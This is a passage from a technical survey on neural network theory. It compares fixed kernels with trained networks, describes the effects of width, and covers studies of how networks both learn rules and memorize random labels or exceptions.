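The final kernel also depends on how much data the network was trained on. When kernels from networks trained on between 500 and about a million images were each fitted to just 500 images, more training images always gave a better kernel. A kernel taken after training on 64,000 images improved slowly with further data, with an exponent of only 0.097. The exponent measures this rate of improvement, so a low value does not mean the kernel's error was high. No single kernel in these experiments matched the network's rate of improvement.

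Vyas and colleagues found that the network and its initial kernel had similar test errors for only about 140 steps, half a pass through the training data. After that, the network's kernel kept improving throughout the part of training they studied. Earlier researchers had reported that the kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then more slowly, but Vyas and colleagues found no such slowdown when they plotted error and time on logarithmic scales.

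These exponents come from two-class image tasks, and the gap could be smaller on other data. Still, the limits on what fixed features can learn suggest a gap of this kind.

### Two effects of width

In the random-feature model, extra width always helps once there are many more weights than examples and the penalty is well chosen. Vyas and colleagues found a different pattern in trained networks. With 4,000 training images, the error of the untrained network's tangent kernel kept falling with width toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The trained network's error fell at first, then rose toward the same value from below.

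Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, help explain this by separating the effects of random starting weights from those of feature learning. They trained three-layer networks on polynomials of the input's component along a single direction, and used the output scale α to control how lazy the training was. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 sets of starting weights.

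Lazy networks always did worse than the infinite-width kernel. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed most of the difference, so the random starting weights were its main cause. Networks with a small α, which learned features, did better than the kernel with intermediate amounts of data but worse once there was enough data.

In networks 1,000 units wide, the random starting weights mattered even for small training sets. Atanasov and colleagues measured the number of training examples, n, at which these weights caused half of the test error, and found that it grew roughly like √N, where N is the width. On this task, the infinite-width error falls like 1/n² and the variance due to the starting weights is of order 1/N, so the two are equal when n is of order √N. If the infinite-width error fell more slowly, as it usually does for images, the same argument would make them equal at a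 larger n.

Feature learning delays the crossing because it aligns the kernel with the target and makes the kernel depend less on the starting weights. In experiments with wide ResNets on CIFAR images, networks that learned features likewise did better, and lazy ones gained more from averaging.

In a network with the lazy scaling, greater width therefore averages out the randomness in the features, which lowers the error, but also reduces how much the features change during training, which can raise it. A fixed kernel reproduces only the first effect, so it cannot explain why a network of moderate width may do better than a very wide one.

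### Learning a rule and remembering exceptions

The models discussed so far fit noise without much harm, but memorization can be useful when the data contain real exceptions to a rule. A language model, for example, has to learn both that English past tenses usually end in "-ed" and that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one predictor can both learn a rule and memorize the exceptions.

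Each input x is a list of d standard normal numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w*·x, where w* is the same for all inputs. With probability ε, its label is a coin flip, which represents an isolated fact. The training data do not mark which labels are random. The rule error is the share of new inputs on which the predictor's output differs from the rule. The recall error is the share of randomly labelled training examples whose labels it gets wrong.

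During learning, the facts act as ordinary label noise that flips a fraction ε/2 of the labels. The model differs from earlier ones only in counting a failure to reproduce a random label as an error.

For wide random-feature models in the proportional regime, the results depend on the two numbers from Mei and Montanari's analysis, μ₁² for the linear part of the activation function and μ*² for the rest. The linear part learns the rule and the nonlinear part stores the exceptions. With squared loss, the penalty that minimises the rule error is

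λ = μ₁² [ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ] − μ*²

or zero if this is negative. We can recognise the quantity in square brackets as a noise-to-signal ratio. A linear function of the input explains a share 2(1 − ε)²/π of the labels' variance, and the remainder acts like noise. For ε = 0.1 the shares are 0.52 and 0.48, so the ideal total penalty is 0.94 in units of μ₁². As before, λ only makes up the difference between this and the kernel's hidden penalty of μ*²/μ₁².

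There are three cases:

- If the hidden penalty is too weak, the best rule error requires a positive λ, and the model no longer fits every random label.
- If it is too strong, λ = 0 is best and recall is perfect, but the model learns the rule less well than another kernel could.
- If it is exactly right, the interpolator has both perfect recall and the lowest rule error that any of these kernels can reach with squared loss.

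The right value depends on the fraction of random labels but not on the amount of data. For ε = 0.5 it is 5.3 instead of 0.94, so a kernel that is ideal for one data set is wrong for another with a larger fraction of random labels.

We can also see how a penalty causes forgetting. Let g be the smooth, linear part of the fitted function. At a training input, the model predicts

f(x_i) = g(x_i) + [ μ*² / (μ*² + λ) ] (y_i − g(x_i))

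With a positive λ, the spike at x_i corrects only a fraction of the difference between g and the label, so the model gets a random label wrong whenever g has the opposite sign and |g| exceeds μ*²/λ.

The table shows the trade-off for ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2, with values calculated from the formulas of Farné and colleagues. No method can have a rule error below 20.1% in this setting.

| Model | Rule error, λ → 0 | Recall error, λ → 0 | Rule error, best λ | Recall error, best λ |
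|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.9% | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| Kernel of erf | 22.1% | 0 | 20.8% | 17% |
| Kernel of max(0, z) | 21.2% | 0 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Kernel with the ideal hidden penalty | 20.8% | 0 | 20.8% | 0 |

With a tuned penalty, the kernels perform equally well on the rule but very differently on recall. Test error alone does not reveal this difference. In this example, interpolation raises rule error by at most 1.3 percentage points for the nonlinear kernels.

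The results change somewhat with the hinge loss, which penalises a prediction only when it is on the wrong side of a margin. The kernel of max(0, z) then reaches a rule error of 20.3%, but no kernel achieves both perfect recall and the lowest rule error available.

With squared loss and large amounts of data, the rule error of every such kernel falls as √(d/n), while that of the best possible method falls as d/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for the kernels but only twice as much for the best method. Farné and colleagues conjecture that the kernels have the same slow rate with hinge loss. They leave open whether a network that trains its first layer could reach the faster rate and still memorize every exception.

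### The same trade-off on CIFAR-10

Farné and colleagues built a similar task from real images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the exceptions were photographs of cars with random labels. They first fitted Gaussian kernels of different widths, with 20% random labels and four examples per input dimension. As in the theory with hinge loss, the kernel with the lowest test error was wider when they tuned the penalty than when they used almost none. The theory did not predict the errors themselves. Two kernels with the same μ₁² and μ*² performed differently on these images, although the theory implies they should perform identically.

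They then asked whether learned features ease the trade-off. This experiment used 6,144 training images, including 1,228 cars, and 2,000 test images of cats and dogs. They compared a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network, each with about 2.74 million weights. They trained each network without a penalty, froze its features, and refitted only the output weights by ridge regression, using λ = 0, 257 positive values of λ, and the limit of infinite λ. They repeated this with five sets of starting weights.

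| Features | Number of output features | Recall of the random labels at the lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, untrained | 14,204 | forgets a substantial fraction |
| Two-layer network, trained | 14,204 | better, but still forgets some |
| Four-layer network, trained | 432 | perfect |

The trained networks also had lower test errors than the fixed features. The four-layer network therefore learned the rule better without losing accuracy on the exceptions. A wide ResNet with 256 output features also had perfect recall at its lowest test error.

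No fixed random layer of the same size could do this, because it would have too few output features. By Cover's result, a single output with 432 fixed features can classify only about 864 examples with random labels, and the task contained 1,228 in addition to the cats and dogs. Untrained four-layer features failed to fit the random labels, so training must have built information about these labels into the features. A wide enough fixed kernel can still recall every exception, but in these experiments it did so with a higher test error.

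The task may have made this easier than usual, because all the exceptions were cars, and a network could separate them from cats and dogs and treat them differently. In the theoretical model, exceptions and ordinary examples look alike. The experiment also does not show that depth alone was responsible, because the networks differed in other ways, such as how they normalised their features.

### Networks that memorise the same random labels

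Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise random labels, but not whether different networks do it in the same way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions differed more and more as training went on, while each network became more confident. Networks trained on the true labels mostly made the same predictions on new images.

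Infinitely wide lazy networks that start with zero output all end at the same function, so 20 of them would agree everywhere. The trained networks disagreed, so the infinite-width kernel does not describe them. Fixed features could still produce disagreement, because narrow random-feature models depend on their random first layer. The networks also disagreed less than they would have if they had chosen their answers independently, which suggests that the images still had some common influence on them.

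Attri and Guth then varied the number of training images from 3,125 to 50,000. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

a + b/n

With a fixed batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for images of random pixels, while b was about 75,000 in all three cases. By this formula, memorising 3,125 random labels takes about 59 epochs and memorising 50,000 takes about 36. The total number of training steps still grows, from about 1,700 to about 17,000, but the network sees each example fewer times when the data set is larger.

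Attri and Guth conclude that the networks do not memorise each label independently, but they do not identify the mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that a network needs a fixed number of steps before it starts memorising quickly. Each step used 108 images, so the term b/n corresponds to about 700 steps whatever the size of the data set, and those steps take fewer epochs on a larger data set. The values of b were nearly equal for the three kinds of data, which fits this explanation, but there was only one run per setting.

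A fixed kernel could reproduce the constant a. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of epochs needed to fit a component depends only on its kernel eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalues stay constant as n grows, as they do for evenly spread inputs, the number of epochs does too. The start-up period is harder to explain this way, because residuals under a fixed kernel decay exponentially from the first step.

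The width needed to memorise the data also grew with n, roughly like n^0.4 for random labels and between n^0.5 and n^0.7 for random pixels. The number of weights in these networks grows like the square of the width, so if memorisation required one weight per example, the width would grow like n^0.5. The counting argument for linearised networks therefore fits these results fairly well, although limiting training to 100 epochs affected the measured widths.

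### Where random labels become readable

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in networks trained on true labels. They gave every ImageNet training image an additional random label from a set of 100,000, and attached a small linear classifier to each of the 12 layers of a vision transformer. They trained only these classifiers on the random labels, so the labels could not affect the network.

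The classifier predicted almost none of the random labels correctly after the first layer, but its accuracy rose with depth to about 70% at the last layer. Predicting a random label requires recognising the individual image, so the later layers made individual training images easier to tell apart, even though the network was trained only to identify what they showed.

When Becker and colleagues froze the network at its random starting weights and trained a new classifier on its final layer, the classifier could not fit the random labels, so training the network's own weights was essential. This does not contradict the theory of random features, because a classifier on a much wider random layer could still fit the same labels. But the theory holds features fixed, so it does not describe how this network's features became more informative during training.

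They also added a penalty that made the random labels harder to read from the last layer. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. It lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and did not help when they trained on small subsets of ImageNet. They suggest that memorising individual images is useful when a data set has only a few examples of each kind. The penalty also made random labels easier to read from layers 2 to 6, so the network had partly moved the information to earlier layers instead of losing it.
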